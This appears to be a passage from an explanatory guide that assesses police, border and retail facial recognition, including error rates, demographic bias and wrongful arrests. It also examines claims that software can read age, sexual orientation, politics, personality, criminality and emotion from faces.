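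A false alert requires a similar-looking person on the watchlist, so the share of false alerts involving each group depends on the makeup of both the watchlist and the crowd. In Grother's results, a Polish-born man and a Ghanaian-born man were falsely matched at most about once in a million comparisons, far less often than two men from the same country. Suppose that 40% of the crowd and 60% of the watchlist are Black, everyone else is white, false matches happen only within a group, and the software is equally accurate for both groups. Both people are then Black in 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of comparisons, and both are white in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%. On average, half of the false alerts would involve Black passers-by, although they are only 40% of the crowd. Among ten false alerts, there would be a 5.5% chance that eight or more involved Black passers-by.

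So the force could be right that its software is not at fault, while Black Londoners still face a higher risk of a wrongful stop because of who is on the watchlist. To separate the two explanations, the force would have to publish the make-up of both the crowd and the watchlist. Even then, ten alerts are too few to rule out a moderate bias. A controlled test can do more because the testers can lower the threshold until there are enough errors to compare. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) reports that the laboratory found settings at which the Metropolitan Police's live system showed no significant difference between groups.

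### Two tests of the Essex system

Essex Police uses live facial recognition software from a different company, Corsight. The force had said it would use a threshold of 0.6 or above to keep false positives equal across groups. Campaigners pointed out that this figure came from the test of the Metropolitan Police's algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Companies score matches on different scales, so the result could not show whether the Essex system was fair.

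The force had also commissioned researchers at the University of Cambridge, who tested its system in the first half of 2025. They had 188 actors walk past the cameras on police vans in Chelmsford during real deployments. At the force's threshold of 55, the system found 50.7% of the actors who were on the watchlist. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that it found men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than others. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, said that an offender walking past these cameras is more likely to be identified if they are Black.

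False alerts were rare, but four of the six people misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of all participants. The researchers thought this unlikely to be due to chance alone. The calculation used for the Metropolitan Police supports that view, giving about a 3.8% probability that four or more of the six would be Black by chance. With so few cases, though, the probability would have been 17% if only three had been Black.

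Essex Police paused its deployments and waited for a second test, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The laboratory ran the software on video of its 401 volunteers walking through crowds in London and Cardiff in 2022. At a threshold of 55, the system found 89% of them, including 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, a difference that was not statistically significant. Part of the difference may come from the location, because more Black volunteers took part on the day at Piccadilly Circus, when the system had its highest success rate. Conditions probably also explain much of the gap between the 89% in this test and the 50.7% in Chelmsford, because the laboratory had asked its volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera.

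To measure false alerts, the laboratory used a watchlist of 180,000 faces, far longer than any the police use. At a threshold of 55, there were seven false alerts, all from three people, which the laboratory considered too few to reveal a difference between groups. At 50, there were 21 from ten people, and the differences were significant. The FPIR was 1.71% for Black volunteers, 0.20% for Asian volunteers and zero for white volunteers. The software therefore treats the groups differently, but at 55 the errors are too rare for this test to measure the gap. The laboratory nevertheless classed the system as "equitable" at 55 because it accepts any difference that is not statistically significant, a rule that makes a small test easier to pass than a large one.

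The length of the watchlist can also affect whether the error rate for a group meets national police guidance, which suggests a rate below one in 1,000. At a threshold of 50, the laboratory estimated that a list of 18,000 faces would wrongly flag about one in 375 Black women who pass the camera. With a list of 1,800 faces, the estimate falls to about one in 3,700.

Essex Police kept its threshold at 55. Its *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains that the police's chief scientific adviser advised against a threshold below 50 except in exceptional cases, and saw no support for one above 55 because the system would then miss more offenders. The force also states that neither study found evidence that the algorithm "disproportionately or excessively falsely identifies individuals". This statement is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge researchers' remark about the four Black people among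 the six, or with the laboratory's results at a threshold of 50.

Deployments resumed in April 2026. The supplier has since announced 57 arrests and no false matches from 353,000 scanned faces, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. This is an encouraging sign that few innocent people are being stopped, but with no errors there is nothing to compare between groups. The figures also don't establish whether the system still finds wanted Black people more often than wanted white people. To check that, the force would need to know which people on the watchlist walked past without an alert, which only a test with volunteers can establish. If false alerts occur, the force will struggle to judge whether they fall unfairly on one group, because it does not routinely record the demographics of its watchlists.

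## Judging face recognition in the field: police, borders and shops

Police forces usually defend live facial recognition by citing how many faces the cameras scanned, how many alerts were wrong and how many people officers arrested. These figures come from real crowds, which a test with volunteers can only imitate. But nobody has a list of everyone who walked past, so the figures leave out some things a controlled test can measure, such as how many people on the watchlist the system missed.

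### From watchlist to deletion

London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition more than any other UK force. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) lists 231 deployments in 2025, up from 23 in 2023. Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, wants the force to stop using the technology, but her report also sets out the force's rules for using it.

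A superintendent or more senior officer normally has to authorise a deployment. The usual reason is that the place is a crime hotspot, an area 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or its rate of increase, is in the top quarter for that part of London. Staff compile the watchlist no more than 24 hours before the deployment. It can include people wanted by the courts, people who have committed a serious crime, and people under court orders or special supervision, such as sex offenders.

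Cameras on a van or lamppost then film everyone who passes. The software compares each face with the watchlist. If a similarity score reaches the threshold, a nearby officer gets an alert, compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach. Essex Police tells its officers to confirm the person's identity before doing anything further. If a face matches nobody, the system deletes that face's data at once, and the London force deletes the watchlist after the deployment.

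The police put up signs so that people can avoid the cameras. Garbett says she has seen deployments outside stations and shopping centres where anyone close enough to read the sign was already on camera. She also doubts that the watchlists are as targeted as the force claims. Nearly every list was longer than the one before, and at one deployment in July 2024 the list held almost 50 faces for every face scanned.

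### Ten false alerts, two error rates

The force's latest annual report covers the year to September 2025.

| What the force counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 3,147,436 |
| Alerts | 2,077 |
| Correct alerts | 2,067 |
| False alerts | 10 |
| Arrests | 962 |

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives a false alert rate of 0.0003%, which is the 10 false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. This is a passer-by's chance of being flagged by mistake, about one in 315,000 per scan. For an officer who has just received an alert, the relevant figure is the share of alerts that were false. Ten of the 2,077 alerts were false (0.48%, or about one in 208), so the positive predictive value was 99.5%.

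These are good results for such a rare target, since only about one face in 1,500 produced a correct alert. South East Londoner, a local news site, reports from deployment records that false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025.

Neither rate shows how many people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed. The force never learns about them, so they appear in the table only as faces scanned. In its two tests, the Essex system found 89% and 50.7% of the people on the watchlist. If the London system also found 89%, its 2,067 correct alerts would imply about 255 misses. At 50.7%, there would be about 2,010. London uses different software, so its real miss rate could be different, and it can't be calculated from the published counts.

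The recorded number of false alerts also depends on whether anyone finds out that an alert was wrong. Officers spoke to six of the ten people for under five minutes each and did not stop the other four. Comparing forces requires knowing how each one records an alert when the person disappears into the crowd before an officer can check.

Fewer than half of the correct alerts led to an arrest. Garbett reports that in 2025 officers arrested 1,130 people after alerts and stopped another 925 without taking further action. Because there were so few false alerts, nearly all of those 925 must have been on the watchlist. Some stops were probably useful checks on people under court orders, and others may have achieved nothing. The figure of 925 includes both kinds, and police don't have to record such stops.

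### What the arrests are worth

The strongest argument for the technology is that it finds people the police already have reason to look for. No officer can memorise a watchlist of thousands of faces. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports that, of the people arrested that year, 549 were wanted by the courts and 347 by the force itself. More than a quarter of the arrests involved violence against women and girls, including rape and strangulation.

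Some of these people had avoided the police for years. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, an alert led officers to someone the courts had wanted for almost ten years for harassing a woman. In Lewisham, the cameras picked out a registered sex offender whose court order banned him from hiding his browsing history. After the alert, officers checked and found that he was hiding it, and he went to prison for 20 months.

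The force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, argues that policing will fail if it cannot keep up with criminals' use of technology, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). His force is also short of money, and it says other ways of finding wanted people take longer, cost more and intrude further on privacy. POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, cites Home Office research from 2025 in which 64% of people supported police facial recognition and 11% opposed it.

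Critics dispute how serious the typical case is. According to Garbett's reading of the annual report, the most common reason for arrest was theft or a related offence, and the report listed no arrests for terrorism. Officers told her in 2026 that the London watchlists contained no missing people, although Essex Police says its deployments have helped to find some. The Metropolitan Police highlights the arrest of a 36-year-old woman who had been at large for over 20 years after failing to appear in court over an assault, but Garbett points out that she was probably about 15 at the time.

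The claim that the cameras save money is harder to check. The force told Garbett that it does not add up the costs of deployments or record the officer hours they take. Without those hours, nobody can compare these arrests with what the officers would have achieved in the same time by knocking on doors or following other leads.

### The Croydon pilot

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police tried cameras fixed to lampposts and other street furniture at the two ends of Croydon's high street. Staff monitored the pictures remotely, which freed the force's vans for use elsewhere. They switched the cameras on only when officers were on the street. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras during 24 operations. Police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 passers-by,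 and there was one false alert.

The force also says that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, and offences against women and girls fell by 21%. The cameras could have contributed to this. Police had linked 61% of the offences behind the arrests to Croydon, so the operations removed some people who were offending locally, and the cameras may have deterred others. But at one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests mean the cameras ran for only about 100 hours, roughly 2% of the six months.

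A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the cameras from that of other changes. Crime may have been falling in similar town centres too, or some of it may have moved a few streets away. The force chose Croydon partly because it was a hotspot, and places chosen after an unusually bad period tend to improve even if nobody does anything. Each operation also brought extra officers to the high street, and their presence alone could deter thieves.

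Police were already using facial recognition in Croydon during the earlier period. Garbett cites the force's figure of 249 arrests from deployments there between the start of 2024 and January 2026. Just over 100 came from the first three months of the pilot, so van deployments had already produced nearly 150. The 10.5% figure therefore cannot show what happens when police introduce the technology.

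A fairer trial would use several similar hotspots, choose at random which ones get cameras, and send the same number of officers to each. The force promised to evaluate the pilot, but its announcement compares Croydon only with itself a year earlier. The closest independent evidence comes from Essex, where the University of Cambridge studied the accuracy of deployments and their effect on crime. The campaign group Big Brother Watch, which opposes live facial recognition, says this research found no noticeable effect on crime during or after deployments. Even if that is right, the result may not apply to Croydon, because Essex used vans in other towns, and a modest effect is easy to miss in crime figures. The London police have not waited for better evidence before planning to expand. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports plans for similar cameras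 in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

### The same technology on the railway and at a port

Croydon's arrests do not predict what cameras will achieve elsewhere. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that London's rail police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces. The trial produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. Croydon had similar numbers of scanned faces and false matches. Results depend heavily on whether people on the watchlist pass the cameras, so a buyer should not estimate arrests at a station by multiplying its passenger numbers by the arrest rate from a busy crime hotspot.

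Immigration officials ran a similarly quiet trial in November 2025 at Holyhead, a Welsh port with ferries to Ireland. During the first three days, the cameras detected 2,038 faces from ten sailings and raised no alerts, according to the Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026). Over the whole trial, the cameras detected about 7,500 faces, and officers intervened twice and made one arrest. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* adds that the organisers aimed for a false alert rate of 0.1% and recorded no false alerts.

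Zero false alerts in 7,500 scans is limited evidence of accuracy. If the true rate were one in 2,500, a trial of this size would still have about a 5% chance of producing none. The result suggests that the system meets the 0.1% target, but it cannot show whether the system is as accurate as London's, which gave one false alert in 315,000 scans. At a port with 10,000 passengers a day, a rate of one in 2,500 would mean four false alerts a day, while London's rate would mean about one a month.

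### When the search supplies the suspect

The Metropolitan Police says it has never arrested anyone because of a false alert from a live system. Most known wrongful arrests come from retrospective searches, where investigators start with a picture of an unknown offender. These searches return a ranked list of candidates even when the offender is not in the database, so someone has to reject the wrong matches. In the wrongful arrests, people failed to do this in several ways.

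Robert Williams's case became public in 2020, when Kashmir Hill reported it in the New York Times. A man had stolen watches from a shop in Detroit in 2018. The Michigan State Police ran a face recognition search on a still from the shop's video, and the results included an old driving licence photograph of Williams. The search report carried a warning that the result was only a lead and not grounds for arrest. A detective then put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the same video. She picked Williams. Police arrested him outside his home in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning he held the still beside his own face, and the difference was obvious.

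The contractor's choice added little to the software's match, because the software had already picked Williams out for looking like the man in the video. Anyone comparing the six photographs with that video was likely to choose him too, whether or not he was the right man. Checking where Williams had been at the time would have given the police evidence that didn't depend on his appearance, but they did not do this before arresting him.

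A real eyewitness doesn't solve this problem. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. They had run a face recognition search on video of a woman returning the victim's phone at a petrol station, and it led to Woodruff's mugshot from 2015. The victim picked her from a line-up, although he had not described a pregnant woman. Police held her for about 11 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police must now have independent evidence before they arrest someone based on a search result or a line-up that follows directly from one.

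In the UK, police arrested an Asian man in January 2026 for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited. Briefly's *Met police to pilot facial recognition identity checks, mayor confirms*, summarising the Guardian, says the software used in a retrospective search had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. According to POST, an operator is supposed to verify each match before passing it to investigators, who can then look for other evidence. Either the operator or the investigators could have stopped the mistake, but nobody established before the arrest that the man had any connection with the city.

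Retrospective searches are routine, with 252,798 in England and Wales in 2024, but they attract less attention than camera vans. The data protection regulator, the ICO, audited five police forces and found that they complied with its rules less well for retrospective searches than for live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

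### How well people check a match

Experiments suggest that human review protects people from face recognition errors less than it appears to. Police forces often respond to concerns about these errors by saying that a person makes the final decision. The Metropolitan Police, for example, promises that a human will always review a match from a retrospective search.

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on a realistic version of the task. Each participant saw a photograph and eight candidates chosen by passport software, and had to decide which of them, if any, was the same person. Students made mistakes about half the time, and passport staff who did this work as part of their jobs were no better. Specialist examiners, who had more training and experience in comparing faces, did about 20 percentage points better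 but still made many errors. A buyer should ask who reviews the matches and how they score on such a test, because years in the job are a poor guide to accuracy.

Reviewers may also be influenced by the software's answer. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked volunteers to rate whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some first saw a label giving an earlier decision, supposedly by a computer or another human. The labels did not change how well volunteers could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, but a "same person" label made them more likely to call any pair a match, whether they thought it came from a human or a computer. An officer who sees an alert before looking at the faces is in a similar position.

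Officers on the street also have to judge matches quickly. Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed the Metropolitan Police's early trials to see how the technology shaped officers' decisions. Their 2019 report describes 42 alerts. Officers caught some of the software's mistakes, rejecting 16 alerts as not credible, and lost four people in the crowd. But of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were the wrong person. The software has improved greatly since then, so officers now see few false alerts, which is better for the public but gives officers little practice at recognising them.

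Shaun Thompson's experience shows how a stop can go wrong even when the person has proof of identity. In February 2024 he was on his way home from volunteering with a group that protects young people from knife crime when live cameras at London Bridge wrongly flagged him. According to South East Londoner, officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, despite several documents showing who he was. The check that should have ended the stop was available from the start, but the officers gave more weight to the alert. (Thompson and Big Brother Watch challenged the force's policy in court and lost.)

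### Searches from an officer's phone

Handheld searches, which UK police call operator-initiated facial recognition, combine features of both methods. An officer photographs someone and compares the picture with a database on the spot. The photograph is usually much better than a CCTV still, and the person is there to answer questions. South Wales and Gwent police use such an app, mainly to identify people who cannot or will not say who they are.

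London's version became public in February 2026, after London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026) reported that the mayor had confirmed a six-month pilot with about 100 devices. At the time, the force still stated on its website that it did not use the technology. Police argue that a quick search can spare someone a trip to the station, because officers may otherwise have to arrest a person to establish their identity. Biometric Update's *London testing facial recognition app for police as another false match surfaces* mentions the same advantage. To test the claim, the force would need to count the arrests the app avoided, the arrests it led to, and the stops officers would not have made without it.

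US immigration officers use a more far-reaching app called Mobile Fortify, which the news site 404 Media revealed in 2025 from leaked emails. 404 Media reported that the app searches government databases with about 200 million images and can return a person's name, date of birth and immigration status. According to an internal government document, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the photographs for 15 years, including those of US citizens.

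With a database of that size, an FPIR of one in 1,000 would require a false match rate of about one in 200 billion. Misidentification is also more serious here than at a phone's lock screen, because it can lead to detention. In 2026, 404 Media reported court testimony that two scans of the same woman had returned two different names, so at least one was wrong.

An officer can limit the damage from a false match by treating the result as a lead and checking it against documents. But Bennie Thompson, a Democratic congressman, said immigration officials had told his staff that they regarded a match as definitive and that an officer could disregard a birth certificate that contradicted it. Under such a rule, a person cannot correct a mistake during the stop, however good their evidence.

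### Shops with watchlists

Retailers use live facial recognition to warn staff about suspected shoplifters. Shoplifting is a real problem, and a thief may well return to the same branch or visit another. But shops' watchlists are often based on CCTV pictures and staff suspicions rather than court records or custody photographs, and shop assistants have little authority or training to check someone's identity.

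The best-documented failure is at Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain that used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. According to a 2023 complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, staff and contractors built a database of tens of thousands of people, many from blurred CCTV stills or phone photographs. When the system reported a match, it alerted employees on their phones, and they followed customers round the shop, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. In one case, the FTC said, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

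Within five days, the system sent more than 900 alerts for the same stored picture from over 130 shops across the United States, more visits than one shoplifter could have made. A daily count of alerts per picture would have exposed the fault, and staff could have deleted the image. But the FTC said Rite Aid did not regularly track false matches, had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, and continued to add poor-quality photographs. One supplier's contract had disclaimed any guarantee of accuracy.

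Rite Aid settled but disputed the allegations, saying they concerned a pilot that ran in a limited number of shops and had ended more than three years earlier. The FTC's order banned the company from using facial recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the pictures it had collected and any algorithms developed from them.

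## Judging claims to read lasting traits from a face

Some software estimates a person's characteristics from a photograph of their face rather than identifying them. Age estimation is the most successful example. Researchers have also published programs that guess sexual orientation, politics, personality and criminality, often by feeding the templates from face recognition software into a simple statistical model.

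### Age

Online services use age estimation to keep children away from material legally restricted to adults. A neural network learns from photographs labelled with people's ages, then estimates the age of a new face in years. NIST tests such software on about 11 million photographs from visa, border, immigration and police records, which include each person's age. The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average difference between the estimated and recorded ages, whether the estimate is too high or too low.

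The leading products now estimate age with an average error of about two to three years. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that NIST ran 2024 software on the photographs from its 2014 test, and the lowest error had fallen from 4.27 years to 3.08. On newer sets of photographs, the leading algorithm's error was between 2.4 and 2.8 years, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*. For ages 13 to 16, the best supplier's error in August 2025 was about 2.0 years and the tenth-best supplier's was 3.86, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*.

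An error of this size matters when someone is close to 18, so services add a safety margin. They typically set a "challenge age" of 25 and ask anyone who looks younger for a document or other proof of age. For one supplier, raising the challenge age from 25 to 31 cut the share of underage people who passed from 2.9% to 0.3% but increased the share of adults wrongly challenged from 8% to 20%.

The errors also differ between groups. In NIST's first report on the new tests, in 2024, every algorithm was less accurate for women than for men. One algorithm judged 6% of 17-year-old men from Eastern Europe and 84% of those from West Africa to be over the challenge age of 25. NIST also tried the software on daily self-portraits that one person took over a decade, and all six systems overestimated the person's age by around five years.

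These are serious faults, but NIST could find and measure them because it knew the right answers. Suppliers can correct them, and buyers can check whether they did. The claims below are much harder to check.

### Sexual orientation

In 2018, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University published the best-known study on predicting a lasting trait, in this case sexual orientation, from faces. They collected 35,326 photographs of white Americans from a dating website and labelled people as gay or straight by the sex of the partners they were looking for. Face recognition software turned each photograph into a template, and the researchers trained a statistical model to distinguish the templates of gay users from those of straight users.

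*A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019) recounts that the model had an AUC of 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women with one photograph per person. People who judged the same photographs scored 0.61 and 0.54. With five photographs per person, the model reached 0.91 and 0.83.

The AUC measures how well the model tells one gay man from one straight man, but outside such a test nobody supplies people in pairs. To see how the model would do in a crowd, suppose that the scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and are equally spread out. Then:

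AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Here d is the distance between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below the point x standard deviations above its average. The √2 appears because the difference between two random scores varies more than a single score does.

An AUC of 0.81 gives a d of 1.24, which means the minority's average score is 1.24 standard deviations above the majority's. A threshold set at the minority's average flags half of the minority and about 11% of the majority. Among 1,000 people of whom 50 belong to the minority, the model flags 25 members of the minority and about 102 other people. The next table repeats the calculation for other accuracies.

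| AUC | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 25 | 381 | 6% |
| 0.68 | 25 | 241 | 9% |
| 0.81 | 25 | 102 | 20% |
| 0.91 | 25 | 28 | 47% |

At 0.81, someone the model flags is four times as likely to be gay as a random person from this crowd. An advertiser might find that useful, because it only needs a group in which the trait is more common. But a relative, employer or police officer who treats the flag as fact about one man would be wrong four times in five.

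Kosinski and Wang's *Author Note* gives a similar calculation for their five-photograph model. Among 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, the 100 highest scorers would include 47 gay men, and the top ten would include nine. This accuracy would be alarming if it held for ordinary photographs of people who had not chosen to disclose their orientation. Kosinski and Wang report similar results with Facebook pictures, but the people in those pictures were also openly gay or straight.

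### The face or the photograph

Wang and Kosinski argued that the model relied partly on the shape of the face. On average, the gay men in their sample had narrower jaws and longer noses than the straight men. They linked these differences to a theory that hormones before birth affect both the face and sexual orientation.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, that many of the visible differences were superficial. For example, the average straight woman in the sample seemed to wear eyeshadow. They surveyed 8,000 Americans about grooming and lifestyle, and answers to eight yes-or-no questions predicted women's sexual orientation with an AUC of 0.70, about the same as the model. They also pointed out that the camera angle in a selfie can enlarge the chin and shrink the forehead, so a model that seems to measure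 jaw shape may be detecting the camera angle.

Leuner repeated the study with 20,910 photographs from other dating sites. The AUC was 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women, so the basic result held, though the model now did better on women. Leuner then reduced each photograph to a grid of 25 coloured squares, too coarse to show any features. A model trained on these still scored 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women. In *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, Dawei Wang (2022) covered all but a thin border of background in each photograph, and software could still classify people better than chance.

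No single difference in grooming fully explains the accuracy of the predictions. When Leuner balanced the photographs so that equal shares of gay and straight men had facial hair, the AUC barely changed. Balancing for glasses also made little difference. Head angle was only weakly related to orientation.

But other explanations remain. Every straight person in Leuner's data came from one website, while over nine in ten of the gay users' photographs he downloaded came from two sites only for gay people. The model may have learned to tell the websites apart. Age and ethnicity could also have helped it, since the straight men were slightly older than the gay men and the sample mixed people from many countries. The outline of the face was one of the best clues in the original study but among the worst in Leuner's, which is hard to explain if both models had found the same biological difference.

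The original accuracy figures are also in doubt. In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, the statistician Andrew Gelman published a reanalysis by anonymous researchers, which he had not checked. The researchers shuffled the records that Wang and Kosinski had posted online, repeated the selection procedure and got AUCs below 0.57. The posted data contain some noise added to protect people's identities, but according to the accompanying notes, this should change the results only minimally.

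Dating photographs seem to carry some information about sexual orientation, but nobody has shown how much of it is in the face. A buyer can use Wang's method to test any product that claims to read faces by asking the supplier to run it with the faces covered. If the product still works, it is using something other than the face.

### Political orientation

Taking the photographs under controlled conditions is a better way to rule out the effects of grooming and camera angle. Kosinski reported in 2021 that software could predict political orientation, with an AUC of 0.72, from the pictures a million people had chosen for their profiles. For *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation* (2023), Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang photographed 591 volunteers at a university. The volunteers wore identical black T-shirts, removed jewellery and make-up, shaved, tied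 back their hair and looked straight at the camera with a neutral expression.

The volunteers also answered five questions about their politics. A model trained on all the other volunteers predicted each person's answers from their face. The correlation between predicted and actual scores, adjusted for age, gender and ethnicity, was 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is good evidence of a real association that clothes, make-up and pose cannot explain. The ethnicity measure was crude, because assistants classified people only as white or non-white, but the result was much the same among white participants alone.

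The association is weak, however. The model's typical error was only about 2% smaller than the error from guessing the average for everyone. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.22 means that the model would correctly identify the more liberal of two random volunteers about 57% of the time. Kosinski and colleagues compare this correlation to the one between job interviews and later job success, which is about as strong. The clearest physical difference was that conservatives tended to have larger lower faces, but that correlation was only 0.14, far too small to guess a stranger's vote from the size of their lower face.

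The reported correlation of 0.21 for human raters was based on the average opinion of 11 raters on the 145 faces that had enough ratings. A single rater did no better than chance. The 0.21 figure was also the highest of 15 results, and with 13 raters, on only 59 faces, the correlation was 0.02.

When Kosinski and colleagues applied the model to official portraits of 3,401 politicians in the US, the UK and Canada, the correlation was 0.13 overall and 0.08 in the UK. It is impressive that a model trained on American volunteers, mostly of student age, worked at all on such different pictures. Still, as the researchers acknowledge, politicians' faces may reflect what each party's voters like in a candidate rather than how conservatives and liberals generally look.

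### Personality and careers

Psychologists often describe personality with five traits, the "Big Five": openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues used software to estimate these traits from photographs of 96,000 business school graduates and compared the estimates with their careers on LinkedIn. This "Photo Big 5" predicted the graduates' business school rank, pay and later advancement. In a newer version of the paper, they say it predicts these outcomes about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background does.

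A score that predicts pay need not measure personality, even though the sample is large and the outcomes are real. If recruiters prefer people who *look* conscientious, software that rates looks will predict who gets the better job, even if those people work no harder than anyone else. Kosinski and colleagues also describe how people who are treated as dominant because of their faces may become more dominant. To show that the software measures conscientiousness, researchers would have to compare its scores with questionnaires or observed behaviour. Showing that it helps employers would require evidence of job performance, because pay and promotion may reflect the same preference for certain faces.

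The project's web page, *AI Prediction of Labor Outcomes*, presents the measure as harder to manipulate than a questionnaire and as having potential for wide use in hiring and promotion. But one of the researchers, Niessner (2025), writes in her slides that the team is not advocating its use to screen workers, and calls the practice "Fundamental Statistical Discrimination". Statistical discrimination means judging someone by the average of people who resemble them. Under such a system, a conscientious applicant whose face scored poorly would lose out and could do little about it.

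### Criminality

Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, trained four kinds of model on photographs of 1,856 people, nearly half of them convicted criminals. They said they had controlled for race, gender, age and facial expression. Their best model classified 89.5% of the photographs correctly, and they concluded that software could validly infer criminality from a face. Another team later reported 97% accuracy.

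*The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020) rebuts both results. Its main objection is that the photographs of criminals and non-criminals differed in ways unrelated to crime, and the models could use those differences to sort them. For instance, if one group's pictures come from police files and the other's from the web, the software can score highly by recognising the type of picture. Controlling for age and expression does not remove this problem. To remove it, both groups would have to be photographed with the same camera, as Kosinski's volunteers were.

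Even a well-designed study could measure criminality only by convictions, and an act may be a crime in one country and legal in another. A model that predicted convictions might be detecting poverty, ethnicity or how courts treat people with certain faces.

An accuracy of 89.5% would also not be enough to pick out criminals in public, because so few people in an ordinary crowd are criminals that most of the people flagged would not be criminals. Wu and Zhang later answered their critics in an addendum with "criminality perceptions" in its title.

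### Whether to publish such studies

Scientists today reject physiognomy, the old belief that a face reveals character, as a pseudoscience with a racist history. Leuner gives an example from South Africa, where zoologists at Stellenbosch University measured the bodies of 133 "coloured" men in 1937. Such work later helped the apartheid state to treat "coloured" people as a separate race in law.

Kosinski and Wang say they wanted to warn people. They used existing software and standard methods, and argue that companies and governments already knew what these tools could do but gay people did not. They cite patents for reading traits from faces. They also point to Kosinski's earlier work on predicting traits from Facebook "likes", and say that Facebook stopped showing likes publicly by default within weeks of that work's publication.

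The psychologist Alexander Todorov, who called the use of AI to read faces "morally abhorrent", replied that merely discussing the possibility could encourage repressive governments to try it. His objection applies even if the software does not work. At the time of Leuner's study, at least eight countries punished homosexuality or homosexual acts with death, and their governments could persecute people the software flagged wrongly as easily as those it flagged correctly. Publishing a high accuracy figure may make such a system look credible, but keeping quiet would not stop a government that already has the photographs and the software.

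The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. The privacy warning holds if anything in a photograph reveals a trait, whether a jaw, a pair of glasses or the lighting, while physiognomy requires the clue to be in the face itself. The results from blurred and masked pictures weaken the case for physiognomy but strengthen the privacy warning, because people cannot protect themselves by hiding their faces. Dawei Wang concludes that the duty to protect them should move to companies and governments. The EU has since banned some systems that infer sexual orientation or political opinions from biometric data.

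## Judging claims to read emotion from faces, voices and bodies

Emotion recognition software estimates what someone is feeling from their face, voice or body. Call centres use it to score their staff, and designers use it to make robots respond to people's moods. The software is harder to test than age estimation, because a feeling may last only seconds and nobody else can observe it directly.

### From a face to the word "angry"

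Programs that analyse faces usually work in four steps:

1. The software finds the face and marks points on it, such as the corners of the mouth and the ends of the eyebrows.
2. It measures how these points move, or passes the pixels straight to a neural network.
3. It compares the result with patterns learned from labelled pictures.
4. It gives a score for each label on a fixed list, for example 70% anger and 10% sadness.

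Many programs describe facial movements with the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It divides expressions into "action units", small movements that trained people can identify on video. In a broad smile, one muscle pulls up the corners of the lips, while another raises the cheeks and wrinkles the skin beside the eyes. A tester can easily check a program's claim that someone's lips moved by comparing its measurements with a trained coder's, but the claim that the person is happy needs further evidence.

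Voice programs measure features such as pitch, loudness and speed, and many also analyse a transcript. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) explain in *What You Feel Is Not What They See* that the sound of a voice mainly conveys how calm or excited someone is, while the words reveal more about whether they are pleased. Newer AI models such as Google's Gemini don't need a fixed list of emotion labels. A user can upload a video and ask how the person in it feels, and the model answers in sentences.

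### Whose answer counts as correct

Developers need examples with known answers to train and test the software. They usually ask people to act out an emotion, or ask onlookers to label what they see. An accuracy of 90% then means that the software identified what the actor was trying to show, or agreed with the onlookers, in 90% of cases. Most datasets don't include people's own reports of what they felt.

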